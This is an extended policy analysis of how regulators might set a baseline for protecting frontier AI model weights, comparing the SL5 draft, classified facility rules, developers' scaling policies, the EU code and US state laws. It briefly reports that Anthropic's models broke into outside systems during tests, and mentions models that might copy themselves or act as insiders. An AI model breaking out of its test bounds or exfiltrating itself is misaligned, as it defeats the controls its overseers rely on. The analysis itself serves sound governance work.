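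What appears to be a preview copy of the SL5 Task Force's website contains revised wording for *Personnel Screening* that sets out two options. The first is a formal partnership in which the government investigates staff and decides who is suitable. The task force says this gives the strongest assurance. The second is the private scheme, which developers could start without the government but which would benefit greatly from government information. The copy is at an unofficial address, so the wording may not be final. If it is genuine, the task force has moved closer to treating private vetting as the second-best choice.

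Some help may be available without full clearances. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* mentions the US administration's pledge to help the private sector, and recommends that AI companies adapt technology control plans, which firms with export-controlled technology have used for decades to manage what foreign employees can access. Because these plans restrict access, they help even when nobody can be certain of a person's loyalties.

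Clearances don't guarantee loyalty either. CNSS assumes that insider threats exist in national security organisations, where many staff have clearances. Clearances and private checks are therefore both imperfect filters, and the weaker one can be acceptable if other controls compensate. Thiergart and colleagues rely on dual authorisation partly for this reason. It works well against one dishonest employee, but less well if private checks cannot detect links to a foreign intelligence service, because the checks could then miss two of its agents.

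### Whether the sector has agreed to it

HSE may recognise guidance that a trade federation or professional institution has agreed, so it matters who backs the draft. Thiergart described the task force in May 2025 as a group of about 40 people. *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, a page by the Institute for Security and Technology, the non-profit that houses the task force, puts the number at about 50. The draft refers to a technical group of 100 people and a group of senior decision-makers.

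The draft acknowledges 19 people by name, including OpenAI's chief information security officer, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer and a former chief information security officer of Google DeepMind. It also acknowledges Rob Joyce, a former cybersecurity director of the National Security Agency. The draft cites the 2014 edition of CNSSI 1253, even though Joyce signed the 2022 edition that replaced it.

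The members of this group know what frontier developers and intelligence agencies can do. But Thiergart and colleagues state that a person's inclusion does not necessarily mean "endorsement of all the contents of this document". The list names individuals, and a company does not adopt the draft by letting an employee comment on it. Thiergart and colleagues also expect the draft to change significantly. The draft is therefore expert advice developed with the sector. It would need a further step, such as a formal vote by the developers, to fit HSE's category of guidance agreed by a sector.

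### The recognition conditions

The government's rules meet condition 1, recognition, for state secrets but not for private weights, because the officials who enforce them have no authority over such weights. The SL5 draft fails the condition outright. The government rules' long official record should still make recognition easier, since a regulator can borrow a standard written for government, as ONR did for civil nuclear sites.

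**Risk, cost and feasibility.** The government's rules do fairly well on condition 2. ODNI tells accrediting officials to keep security improvements "within acceptable cost", and agencies and contractors have built SCIFs under ICD 705 since 2010, so the rules are feasible for SCIFs. But an office-sized SCIF is much simpler than a data centre with thousands of chips, and the draft adds requirements that nobody can fully meet yet. Thiergart and colleagues want the chip to control its own memory protection, but they report that on NVIDIA's Blackwell chips this protection depends on the host computer's processor. They also say that the best available tools for spotting malicious training data are insufficient against sophisticated attackers. According to a biography of Thiergart by MATS, a research training programme, her team is now prototyping mock SL5 data centres with frontier developers.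 That work could show which requirements are feasible.

Both the government's rules and the draft satisfy condition 3 by relying heavily on engineering. Sealed rooms, shielding, air gaps and limits on outgoing data all work whether or not the staff follow instructions. Vetting is the main exception, which the condition allows.

The classified rules are clear about when they apply, because particular duties follow once an official classifies the information. The draft has no equivalent trigger. It protects "covered models", which each developer identifies by setting its own capability thresholds, so a developer could avoid the entire standard by setting its thresholds slightly above its best model's capabilities. The draft also leaves open which parts of ICD 705 apply, since that depends on whether the developer is worried only about stolen weights and keys or also about sabotage and stolen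 techniques. A regulator would have to decide which models are covered and which parts of ICD 705 apply.

**Clear specification.** For years, ICD 705 and its supporting documents have been detailed enough for inspectors to use. The draft meets condition 5 in some places, such as the requirement for two network encryption devices from different suppliers, but it has important gaps elsewhere. It leaves undecided how fast data may leave an enclave, how much shielding the racks need, and whether an enclave should be a rack, a room or a building.

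### New data centres first

If a regulator accepted the construction rules as good practice, it could apply HSE's distinction between new and existing plant. New data centres for the most capable models would have to comply, while existing ones would adopt the missing measures so far as was reasonably practicable. Thiergart and colleagues support this indirectly, since they focus on measures that developers cannot add at short notice and want designers to build in protection against emanations from the start.

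The government's rules also distinguish between new and existing systems. When ODNI replaced ICD 503 in October 2024, it let agencies keep running systems they had authorised under the old policy. Systems that entered service later had to meet the new policy, as did old systems that came up for reauthorisation. The rule covers individual "items of IT" as well as whole systems. For an AI developer, each new order of chips would therefore have to meet current requirements, even if the building was ten years old. This is a sensible way to define what counts as new, because developers replace chips much more often than buildings.

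Concessions for old facilities need limits. ODNI's *ICS 705-2*, in what seems to be an older edition, lets some SCIFs that have lost their accreditation regain it under their original standards, but only once, and only if they have spent less than a year in lower-grade use. Pressure on existing facilities is also growing. The Security Industry Association (SIA, 2026) discusses a memo on secure facilities whose rationale is that Russia and China have become much better at stealing secrets since 2010. SIA concludes that American firms must invest in modernising their sites.

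Existing data centres should not get a blanket exemption from the standard. Sealed walls and shielding are expensive to add to a working building, but a developer can introduce dual authorisation, signed code and better vetting almost anywhere, so these measures should apply to both old and new sites.

A harder case is a new data centre that will hold ordinary models at first but might later hold a much more dangerous one. The task force wants developers to be able to switch to SL5 within six months of deciding to, which would be impossible if they had to rebuild the walls. As an invented example, the enclosure and shielding might cost £30m if included in the original design and £150m if added later. Including them from the start would then be cheaper on average if the chance of needing them is above 20 per cent (30 ÷ 150). The risk of theft during a long refit, which this calculation leaves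 out, would justify including them at a lower probability.

A regulator could therefore require new sites to have the structure needed for SL5 without requiring every developer to operate at SL5 immediately. It would first need real cost figures. Thiergart and colleagues do not estimate the cost of their measures, and the tens of billions of dollars in Nevo's proposal would pay for entire data centres rather than the extra security. Contractors that have built SCIFs could supply figures for walls and shielding, but only the developers can measure the cost of slower research inside an enclave.

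## Testing developers' own commitments

Several frontier developers have published policies on protecting weights. These policies are attractive as a baseline because a company is unlikely to promise a measure it thinks is impossible. But the policies are voluntary, and the companies can change them.

### What five developers promise

Most of the policies take an "if-then" form: if a model reaches a stated level of dangerous capability, the developer will adopt stronger safeguards, including better protection for the weights. The newest is Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July. Four others are more than a year old, and the companies may have revised them since: the second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025), Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework (September 2025), Meta's Frontier AI Framework (February 2025) and xAI's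 Risk Management Framework (August 2025).

| Developer | Attackers named | Measures named | Trigger | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Most attackers, but not sophisticated insiders or insiders working for a state | "ASL-3" security controls, and goals in a separate roadmap | Models that could help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons | Chief executive and a responsible scaling officer; outside reviewers in some cases |
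| OpenAI | None | Broad categories of security control | "High" capability in biology and chemistry, hacking, or AI self-improvement | An internal advisory group; company leaders decide and a board committee oversees them |
| Google DeepMind | Those of the recommended RAND level | Security roughly at SL2, SL3 or SL4 | A set capability level for each kind of risk | Internal councils |
| Meta | None | Access for a small team only; protection against hacking and theft | "High" or "critical" risk | Company managers |
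| xAI | A motivated non-state attacker | None in detail | None; applies to its models generally | Company staff |

None of the five commitments gives an inspector everything needed to check it. xAI names an attacker but not the measures that would stop one, so its promise is a goal in the same sense that SL3 can be. Meta limits its promise for the most dangerous models to protections that are technically feasible and "commercially practicable". This is a weaker test than ALARP, which disregards what the duty holder can afford.

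AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the April 2025 version, asks OpenAI to say which attackers it plans to withstand and which it does not. It also points out that OpenAI had not yet specified how it would respond to models at "Critical", the framework's highest capability level. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* reported preliminary evidence that the company's Astra model might reach that level in hacking. OpenAI was by then rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). A regulator that had adopted the framework as its baseline would have had no standard for the most dangerous model when it needed one.

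### ASL-3 and the insiders it leaves out

Anthropic has published more about its security than the other developers and changed its promises more visibly. The first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), in September 2023, defined "AI Safety Levels" (ASLs), each a set of safeguards for models of a given capability. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company committed to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level.

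In October 2024 Anthropic described the security controls it planned for ASL-3. Employees would get only temporary access to the weights, and would need a hardware security key, a stated reason and a colleague's approval. Researchers would use tools that did not expose the weights directly. Staff computers would run only approved software, fake weights would lure intruders, and specialists would sweep offices for listening devices. Several of these measures also appear in RAND's list for SL3. Anthropic called the descriptions non-binding but said many of the controls were already in place.

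Anthropic activated ASL-3 in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. Its announcement, *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections*, added preliminary limits on how fast data could leave the systems holding the weights, a measure the 2024 plan had not mentioned. RAND puts the hardware version of these limits at SL4. In its post on the policy's third version (Anthropic, 2026), Anthropic wrote that it had been able to adopt the ASL-3 safeguards on its own and "at reasonable costs to the operation of the company".

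Eight days before activating the ASL-3 standard, Anthropic narrowed it. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) excluded all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones from the threats the standard covers. Until then, it had excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", meaning skilled employees whom a foreign state has recruited or coerced. Despite the similar names, ASL-3 therefore differs from RAND's SL3, which covers insiders.

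Anthropic justified the change by saying it was concerned about large numbers of people using an unguarded model, which it thought they were more likely to get by bypassing the safeguards than through theft. It also argued that few employees could steal the weights, so they added little to the risk. The argument is reasonable if the thief keeps the copy private, but a single insider who posted the weights online would make the unguarded model available to everyone at once.

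The change may have been correct, and Anthropic published its reasons. But it shows that a company that controls its own minimum can lower it. Anthropic removed a class of attacker from the standard, based on its own estimate, shortly before it had to comply.

### Plans for one company and recommendations for all

Under version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic promised not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (February 2026) replaced that promise with a list of what the company plans to do whatever its competitors do, and a list of what it recommends for the whole industry but says it "cannot commit to following" alone. The current lists compare as follows on weight security.

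| What the model can do | Anthropic's own plan | Its recommendation for every developer |
|---|---|---|
| Significantly help people with basic technical training make known kinds of chemical or biological weapon | Keep ASL-3 protections or better | Precautions against opportunistic theft |
| Stand in for the rare specialists needed to develop new chemical or biological weapons | At least ASL-3, applied to more uses | Security roughly in line with RAND SL4 |
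| Automate or dramatically speed up AI research | Research projects on extreme security; central logs of all critical development work, analysed by AI | Security roughly in line with RAND SL4, and protection against the most privileged insiders, including the chief executive |

Anthropic's reason is a collective action problem. If it paused to improve its safeguards while others went ahead, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. This reasoning holds for theft when rivals have similar models. Suppose a thief has a 20 per cent chance of stealing either of two equally capable models held by different developers. If one developer cuts its risk to 2 per cent, the thief can still attack the other with a 20 per cent chance of success, so society gains very little until both have improved.

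This is a good reason to set a common baseline, but it doesn't justify having none. The argument also fails when one developer is well ahead, because a thief then has no equivalent model to steal elsewhere. Anthropic accepts this point in an appendix to the policy. If it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay development until it can make a strong argument that the risk is contained or no longer believes it has a significant lead.

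The company's other evidence is weaker. To illustrate how hard the higher levels are, Anthropic quotes RAND's judgement that SL5 is out of reach for now. But the company recommends SL4, which RAND did not describe as impossible. The quotation about SL5 therefore does not show that SL4 would cost too much for one company, although that may well be true.

The appendix also contains the closest equivalent in the five policies to HSE's rule on rising standards. Anthropic will make a significant effort to match a competitor's safeguard if it has strong evidence that the safeguard is significantly better than its own and that it could match it at comparable or lower cost. This cost test is much less demanding than HSE's. If a measure costs a rival £20m and would cost Anthropic £35m, the clause may not apply. If the benefit were £10m, the cost to Anthropic would be 3.5 times the benefit, and ALARP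 with a disproportion factor of 10 would still require Anthropic to adopt the measure. Anthropic also does not promise to delay anything while it catches up, and it can rarely have strong evidence about measures that rivals keep secret.

### Moving triggers

Anthropic revised version 3.0 four times in less than five months. It kept the references to SL4 but changed the descriptions of the models that should have SL4 protection. In February 2026, a model would have crossed the AI research threshold if it could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 pace, into one. Under version 3.4, a model crosses it if it can replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The company will also treat the threshold as crossed if the overall pace of progress doubles and automation is plausibly a substantial cause. If the pace held steady, the threshold would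 not be crossed, even if progress would have slowed sharply without AI tools.

These revisions are not clearly self-serving. Anthropic says thresholds have proved far more ambiguous than it expected, and the weapons threshold it adopted in May 2026 covers events comparable to COVID-19, while the February version covered only far worse events. Anthropic also logs each change publicly. Still, a regulator could not let a company define a threshold that the company may be about to cross.

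Anthropic puts its security goals in a separate roadmap and describes them as public goals rather than hard commitments. In the October 2026 edition, it aims to complete "a strong majority" of a list of security improvements by July 2027 (Anthropic, 2026). Anthropic withholds the list because publishing it would help attackers. ONR also withholds parts of its nuclear security standard, but its inspectors, who do not work for the operator, have the full text.

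Outside checks on Anthropic are limited. Its policy requires an external review of a risk report only if the report covers a model past the AI research threshold and the public version omits important information. The trust that helps govern the company can request a review at other times. A separate outside review, about once a year, examines whether Anthropic followed its procedures, not whether the results were good enough. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, objects in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company promises a good argument and then decides what counts as one. Anthropic partly concedes this, writing that developers may differ widely over what makes a good risk assessment and that the best solution is probably for third parties to judge every frontier developer's arguments.

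### When custom becomes good practice

Two court cases address how far an industry's usual practice can determine what the law requires. They inform the argument here but don't settle it, because both concern compensation after harm rather than a regulator's decision in advance, and one is American.

In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), two tugs were towing coal barges from Virginia to New York in March 1928 when a gale sank two of the barges off New Jersey. Government stations had radioed storm warnings, but neither tug had a working receiver. The owner could say that tug owners did not generally supply receivers. The federal appeals court held that the tugs were unseaworthy without reliable receivers and that their unseaworthiness directly caused the losses.

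Judge Learned Hand found that there was no custom, since some owners had fitted receivers and others had not. A suitable set was cheap and reasonably reliable. In those circumstances, he thought, the court could say that the owners who considered the device necessary were right and the rest too slack. Lawyers usually remember the case for his remark that "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting new devices, and that a trade may never set its own tests, but the decision did not depend on so broad a rule.

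That narrower ground is more useful for model weights, because it lets a regulator cite one developer's affordable and reliable measure against the rest without showing that the whole industry was negligent. The comparison with radio sets is strongest for cheap measures such as dual authorisation, and it does not extend to a sealed data centre, which costs far more.

*Baker v Quantum Clothing* (2011) shows that following an official standard can protect an employer from liability. Knitting industry workers in Derbyshire and Nottinghamshire sued over hearing damage from noise of 85 to 90 decibels. A 1972 government code of practice had set the limit at 90 decibels, and new regulations did not replace it until 1990. The Supreme Court held, by three to two, that an ordinary employer who kept to the code's limit in the disputed years had not been negligent. The majority also held that whether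 a workplace was "safe" under the Factories Act 1961 depended on the standards of the time, so these employers had not broken the Act either.

The court did not treat a code as conclusive. Lord Dyson said that a code might not protect an employer who followed it if, for example, heavy lobbying had weakened it, apathy prevailed in the field, or it had fallen behind the science. Under *Stokes v Guest, Keen and Nettlefold* (1968), which the court relied on, an employer may follow a recognised general practice unless common sense or newer knowledge shows it is clearly bad. An employer who knows more than average about the risk may have to take more than average precautions.

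A developer could not rely on *Baker* by following its own policy, because that policy is not an official code. The case matters more as a warning to anyone writing an official code. The 90-decibel limit protected employers from liability for well over a decade while some of their workers lost hearing. If a regulator recognised ASL-3 as it stood in May 2025, a developer that did not guard against sophisticated insiders would have a strong defence until the regulator changed its position.

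Together the cases suggest that the number of developers using a measure cannot settle whether it is good practice, because a common measure may be too weak and a rare one may already be what a careful company would use. This fits HSE's doctrine, in which custom counts only once the regulator has accepted it. Wide use helps the regulator decide, mainly because it shows that the measure works and that companies can afford it.

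### Guidance from the sector

HSE may also recognise guidance agreed by a trade federation. Such guidance would have advantages over a single company's policy, because no one member could quietly rewrite it and rivals would have tested its wording against their own systems. The Frontier Model Forum is the obvious body to write it. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the forum in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined the following year.

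*Foundational Security Practices*, an issue brief the Forum published in 2024, has the right kind of author for HSE's category, but it offers advice and does not bind members. As its title suggests, it covers basic security, and unlike RAND it does not set graded requirements for weights. A regulator could use it to show that developers accept the ordinary controls, but few people dispute those controls.

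A joint standard, unlike a single company's policy, also needs its members' agreement, and they tend to settle on what the least prepared member can already meet. The lobbying that worried Lord Dyson would then happen inside the drafting group. The regulator would have to compare the standard with the best member's practice before recognising it.

### The recognition conditions

The commitments fail condition 1 because no regulator has recognised any of them as sufficient. OpenAI (2026) and Anthropic have published separate documents on complying with new frontier AI laws, but those laws concern what developers must publish and do not make a company's chosen security measures a legal standard.

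On condition 2, the companies know more about cost and feasibility than anyone else, and Anthropic does discuss the risk to society. But each company weighs the cost to itself against a harm that would fall mostly on others. Meta does this explicitly when it refers to commercial practicability.

Anthropic's ASL-3 plan does well on condition 3. It relies more on temporary access, hardware keys and software that blocks unapproved programs than on instructions to staff. The other policies contain too little detail about particular measures to be judged on this condition.

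The policies are most useful on condition 4, scope, because Google DeepMind and Anthropic both provide a rule linking capabilities to security levels, which RAND left out. Google DeepMind recommends SL4 for models that could fully automate the work of an AI research team, and Anthropic recommends roughly SL4 for much the same ability. They agree less on weapons. Google DeepMind recommends only SL2 for models that would give significant help to less skilled people seeking to cause mass casualties, while Anthropic applies ASL-3 to similar models. Both companies present the higher levels as advice to the field, and Google DeepMind also warns that its own adoption may depend on what others do. But a regulator looking for a trigger for SL4 could start with automated AI research, since two leading developers have publicly recommended roughly that level for it.

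Most of the commitments fail condition 5. An inspector cannot check whether a company meets "security standards sufficient to stop a non-state attacker", or compare its security with a list that it has withheld. Anthropic has also moved away from detailed lists on principle. Its current policy describes them as "overly rigid" for future models, and Anthropic prefers to require an argument about which attackers a developer can stop. That may suit a company's planning, but the regulator would again have to rely on the disputed estimates that good practice is supposed to avoid.

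### What a working measure proves

The history of Anthropic's policy shows why no developer's policy can serve as the baseline. A minimum that the duty holder can lower gives the public no assurance when compliance becomes expensive. Nathan Calvin, a critic whose complaints are listed in thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, describes version 3.0 of the policy as abandoning the company's unilateral commitments to slow down or stop. Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks* reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, now believes voluntary commitments are not enough without enforceable standards.

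A company can withdraw a promise more easily than a measure it has already put in place. Once one developer has a measure running, neither that developer nor its competitors can easily call it impracticable. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) makes a similar claim about his company's strategy, which he says is meant to show by example that responsible practices are possible and to use competition for staff and customers to spread them.

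Anthropic's work on isolated networks shows how quickly such evidence can change. In February 2026 the company listed a small mock-up of a highly secure research environment as a possible project. By May, according to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), it was sceptical that isolated networks would be feasible within one to two years. In October it reported that it had built prototype environments, was running real workloads in them to measure lost productivity, and planned to run some models for users in isolated environments soon. It had not built the matching physical security. At the end of November, Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reported that the company had set up highly restricted computing clusters for training and running its most sensitive models.

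If a developer had cited Anthropic in May to tell a regulator that isolation was infeasible, the regulator could have cited Anthropic six months later to challenge that claim. The regulator would have needed to be careful, because a "highly restricted" cluster may still have outside connections, and a prototype does not prove that a measure works at full scale. Even so, the burden of proof would have shifted to the developer if it still objected.

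According to the same reports, Anthropic postponed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, partly to better protect its weights, and moved more than 100 additional staff to safety and security work. Amodei called the delay substantial in an industry where the leading American companies are often only a few months apart. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, reports that he may extend it if progress by January is unsatisfactory. Anthropic acted without waiting for its rivals, which weakens the claim that competition rules out security measures that delay training and require many staff, at least on this scale.

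Outsiders cannot easily confirm any of this. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post, points out that Anthropic is the only source for the original training date and the delay. The post also reports that the company's share prospectus disclosed a delay of more than a month to harden its defences against weight theft. It accepts that the schedule probably did change, because a false statement in the prospectus would carry legal risk. A regulator would want stronger proof. It could send inspectors to see the measure in operation, then tell other developers what it had established without naming the site or describing the details.

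Evidence from one company also has to be assessed one measure at a time. In 2025, Anthropic had limits on outgoing data, a measure beyond what RAND expects at SL3. But in August 2026, after Anthropic's models had broken into outside systems during tests, ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents* listed blocking outbound traffic by default on computing clusters among the improvements the company was making. The moderate NIST baseline already includes that control. A regulator that copied all of Anthropic's practice in 2025 might have adopted the advanced limits on outgoing data but left out this standard control.

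Another developer may have good reasons not to adopt a proven measure. It might rent computers that a cloud company controls, use chips that lack the necessary features, or serve far more users from each copy of the weights. Under HSE's approach, it would have to show that the difference matters and offer an alternative at least as effective. It could not omit the measure just because its own policy did not mention it.

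Developers may respond by keeping their best measures secret, since any measure they reveal could become compulsory. Confidential inspection would reduce this problem, because the regulator would learn what each developer could do whether or not the developer disclosed it publicly.

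## What laws and official codes recognise so far

No regulator has accepted any of the four candidates as sufficient protection for frontier weights, so none of them is good practice in HSE's sense. But several governments have begun to regulate or advise on weight security. An authority can name a standard, which inspectors can apply directly, or set an outcome and leave developers to work out the measures. It can also require developers only to disclose what they do, which may not change their measures at all. The European Union has come closest to naming a standard, while the American states have mostly chosen disclosure.

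### The EU code's security commitment

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on providers of "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", which are roughly the most advanced models on the European market. One duty is to ensure an adequate level of cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure. The Act sets this outcome without defining what is adequate. To help providers comply, the European Commission appointed independent experts to draft a voluntary code, the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, which it published in July 2025. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues led the work on the safety and security chapter.

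The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the final text of the code. Under Commitment 6, a company that signs it must protect a model until the company securely deletes the weights or releases them to the public. The company first defines a security goal, which specifies the attackers it intends to stop. These must include outsiders not working for a state, insiders, and any other attackers the company expects, given what its models can do now and may do later. The company then implements a list of measures, each tied to one of 25 objectives.

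| Part of the list | Objectives | Examples of measures | What the list leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| General security | 4 | Multi-factor authentication; email filters; regular software updates | How soon to install an update |
| Stored weights | 6 | A register of all copies; alerts if someone copies weights to an unmanaged device; 256-bit encryption | When weights must stay encrypted during use |
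| Access through software | 4 | Permission only for people and programs that need it, checked every six months; limits on output | How many people may have direct access; how low to set the limits |
| Insiders | 4 | Background checks; staff training; isolation of models that might copy themselves | How thorough the checks must be |
| Assurance | 7 | Trial attacks; integrity tests for staff; a team that responds to alarms | How often to test, and how skilled the testers must be |

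These measures come from several of RAND's levels, with 256-bit encryption at SL2, background checks at SL3 and integrity tests at SL4. But the list omits dual authorisation, and it includes limiting the number of people with direct access without giving a figure. A signatory could therefore let 100 people each copy the weights without a second person's approval, whereas RAND allows at most 20 at SL3. If each person has the 1 per cent yearly chance of being a willing thief assumed earlier, the chance that at least one is willing is about 63 per cent among 100 people and 18 per cent among 20.

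Signatories may phase in the measures as a model becomes more capable. Each company defines its own risk tiers and describes the safeguards it would need at each, so the code, like RAND's lists, does not specify what level of security a given capability requires. The code does exempt a model if it is less capable than one whose weights anyone can download, because a thief would gain little by stealing it.

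### How SL3 dropped out of the final text

The European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) was more demanding. It would have required signatories to meet "at least the RAND SL3 security goal or equivalent" and to stop well-resourced and motivated attackers below state level, including human insiders and AI systems acting as insiders. It also provided for higher goals such as SL4 or SL5. The change came late, since the Commission's announcement, *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published*, described the draft as starting the final drafting round.

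The code's final text mentions RAND only in its reporting rules. Signatories must explain how far their measures align with international standards or other relevant guidance, such as RAND's report. A company can therefore report that it falls short of SL3 without breaking the commitment, if it meets the goal it chose.

This lets signatories plan for very different attackers. One might plan for a criminal syndicate with $1m and a skilled insider, and another for lone hackers and careless employees. Both could claim to cover outsiders and insiders. Excluding sophisticated insiders is a realistic choice, since Anthropic's ASL-3 standard has done so since May 2025. The Commission could object that the second signatory's goal leaves an unacceptable risk of theft, but it would then have to argue about the probabilities and harms that a baseline is supposed to keep out of the discussion.

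There were reasonable arguments against naming SL3. The draft adopted RAND's goal, which is much harder to inspect than RAND's list, and RAND wrote neither as a compliance regime. A reference to a 2024 report would also have become dated. But the drafters could have described the SL3 attackers in their own words and kept the list of measures alongside that description. An inspector would then have had measures to check, and the company could have justified any substitute against a fixed class of attackers.

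### Alternatives and the "state of the art"

A signatory may replace a listed measure, for instance because of how its computers are set up, with an alternative that achieves the same objective. It must justify the alternative in a report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. The code's test can be much weaker than HSE's, which would require the alternative to be at least as effective as the original.

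The difference depends on how the code words each objective. The objective of limits on output, for example, is "reduction of the risk" that someone will extract the weights. Suppose that such limits would cut the yearly chance of theft by this route from 10 per cent to 2 per cent, and that a company proposes a cheaper measure that would cut it to 7 per cent. Both reduce the risk, so the cheaper measure arguably achieves the objective, although HSE would reject it. This is harder to argue for objectives that call for "prevention". The alternative must also be good enough for the company's security goal, but that rules out weak measures only if the goal is demanding.

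One of the code's recitals, which state the principles behind the commitments, is closer to HSE's rule. It says that alternatives with "equal or superior safety or security outcomes" and greater efficiency deserve recognition and possibly wider adoption. The recital encourages innovation, but the looser test for departing from the list still applies.

In another recital, signatories accept that appropriate measures will often mean adopting at least the state of the art, unless a less advanced method can "conclusively" rule out the systemic risk. This is a higher starting point than HSE's, because the state of the art is closer to what HSE calls best practice than to the legal minimum.

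The code's exception also sets a different test from HSE's. HSE compares two measures, so a developer needs to show only that the chance of a successful attack, *s*, is no higher with the substitute. Under the exception, the developer has to show that almost no risk remains, meaning that *a* × *s* × *H* is close to zero. Nobody can show that an intelligence service has no chance of success, so a developer could use the exception only by showing that *H* is negligible because the model is too weak to do serious harm. The exception is therefore harder to use for dangerous models than for harmless ones, which seems right, although it relies on the developer's own tests of what its model can do.

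The code also departs from HSE, which holds large and small firms to the same standard, by allowing simplified compliance for small and medium-sized companies where this is proportionate. These concessions mostly concern reporting, and few small companies can afford to train a frontier model, so the difference probably matters little for weight security.

### What a signatory gains in law

Samwald and colleagues state at the start of their chapter that following the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is not "conclusive evidence of compliance", and the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* page describes the code as a way for providers to demonstrate compliance. The article of the same name on Kris Yotam's wiki, a copy of an encyclopedia article, overstates the protection by claiming that regulators will assume that a company following the code meets the matching legal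 duties.

Under Article 55 of the Act, a provider is presumed to comply only if it follows a harmonised standard, which a European standards body writes at the Commission's request. The third draft described the code as a possible bridge until such a standard exists. A provider that follows neither the code nor a harmonised standard has to use other adequate means to show the Commission that it complies.

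The code therefore has less legal force than HSE's Approved Codes of Practice, since following it is not enough in itself. The Commission and the board of member states assessed it as adequate in August 2025, which is more official acceptance than any other document on weight security has received. However, they accepted it as a means of showing compliance, without finding that its measures are sufficient for any particular model.

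Providers have had to meet the Act's duties since August 2025, except that models already on the market before then have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission has been able to enforce the duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model, order the provider to reduce a risk, and restrict or withdraw the model. It can also fine the provider up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15m, whichever is higher.

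The Commission enforces the Act, not the code, so a signatory that neglects a measure listed in the code breaks the law only if its security is also inadequate under the Act. The Commission does not appear to have published a decision on what adequate security for weights requires. Such a decision would do more than another voluntary document to create good practice in HSE's sense.

The code gives the Commission the information it would need. Signatories must send the AI Office a report on each model by the time they put it on the market, including all the security measures and redacting only what national security law requires. The AI Office could compare these reports and identify measures that several companies have made to work. However, a company that keeps its most capable model for its own researchers might never have to report on it, even though that model would be the most valuable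 to steal.

The experts who led the drafting also doubted that the Commission was ready. In a statement published with the code, they called for 100 staff in the Commission's AI safety unit, regular updates to the code (perhaps every two years), and emergency updates in exceptional cases. Two years is a long time in this field, but it compares well with the nine years or so for which HSE relied on OG86. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the chapter as a "minimum standard of practice" that may shape expectations elsewhere. The chapter could shape expectations about the measures it lists, but it is unlikely to do so for the level of protection, because each signatory sets its own.

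### Three state laws on disclosure

California, New York and Illinois have passed similar laws on frontier AI. The main duties apply to companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and had revenue above $500m in the previous year. Each of these companies must publish a framework describing how it manages catastrophic risks.

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, 2025) includes weight security among the ten topics a company's framework must cover. The company must describe its "cybersecurity practices to secure unreleased model weights" against unauthorised modification or transfer by insiders or outsiders. It must also describe its approach to incorporating national and international standards and "industry-consensus best practices". The law does not name any standards or specify how good the company's practices must be.

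SB 53 requires a company to comply with its own framework as well as publish it. This makes a voluntary promise enforceable as long as it stays in the framework. The company may still weaken the promise if it publishes the change and a justification within 30 days. Anthropic could have narrowed ASL-3 as it did in May 2025 without breaking this rule.

Only California's Attorney General can bring a case, and the penalty is at most $1m for each violation. Legislators reduced this from $10m, according to an analysis for the State Assembly. If a company has promised a measure that costs $50m a year, a $1m penalty gives it little reason to keep the promise, although it would also have its reputation to consider.

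The public may not learn much from a framework either. A company may redact details to protect its cybersecurity or trade secrets, as long as it explains the redactions and keeps the full text for five years. It has good reasons to redact, but SB 53, unlike the EU code, does not require it to send the full text to a regulator.

Under the duty to report incidents, the theft of weights counts as a "critical safety incident" in its own right only if it results in death or bodily injury. A developer that discovered that a foreign intelligence service had copied its best model would not have to report the theft under that heading unless someone was killed or injured as a result. The law will therefore do little to fill the gap in data on weight thefts.

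California can recognise outside standards, but only for incident reports. Its Office of Emergency Services may designate a federal law or guidance document with equivalent reporting rules, and a company that follows it satisfies the state's reporting duty. This is very close to how HSE recognises good practice. The office does not have the same power over weight security, but the legislature could grant it with a short amendment.

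The New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, the amended text of the state's RAISE Act, repeats the item on weights almost word for word but requires a description "in detail". The penalty is up to $1m for a first violation and $3m for later ones. The governor signed the amendment in March 2026, and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Large developers must also file a statement with a new office in the Department of Financial Services before they develop or operate a frontier model in the state. The statement covers only the company's identity, addresses, owners and contacts, so filing it is not a form of accreditation.

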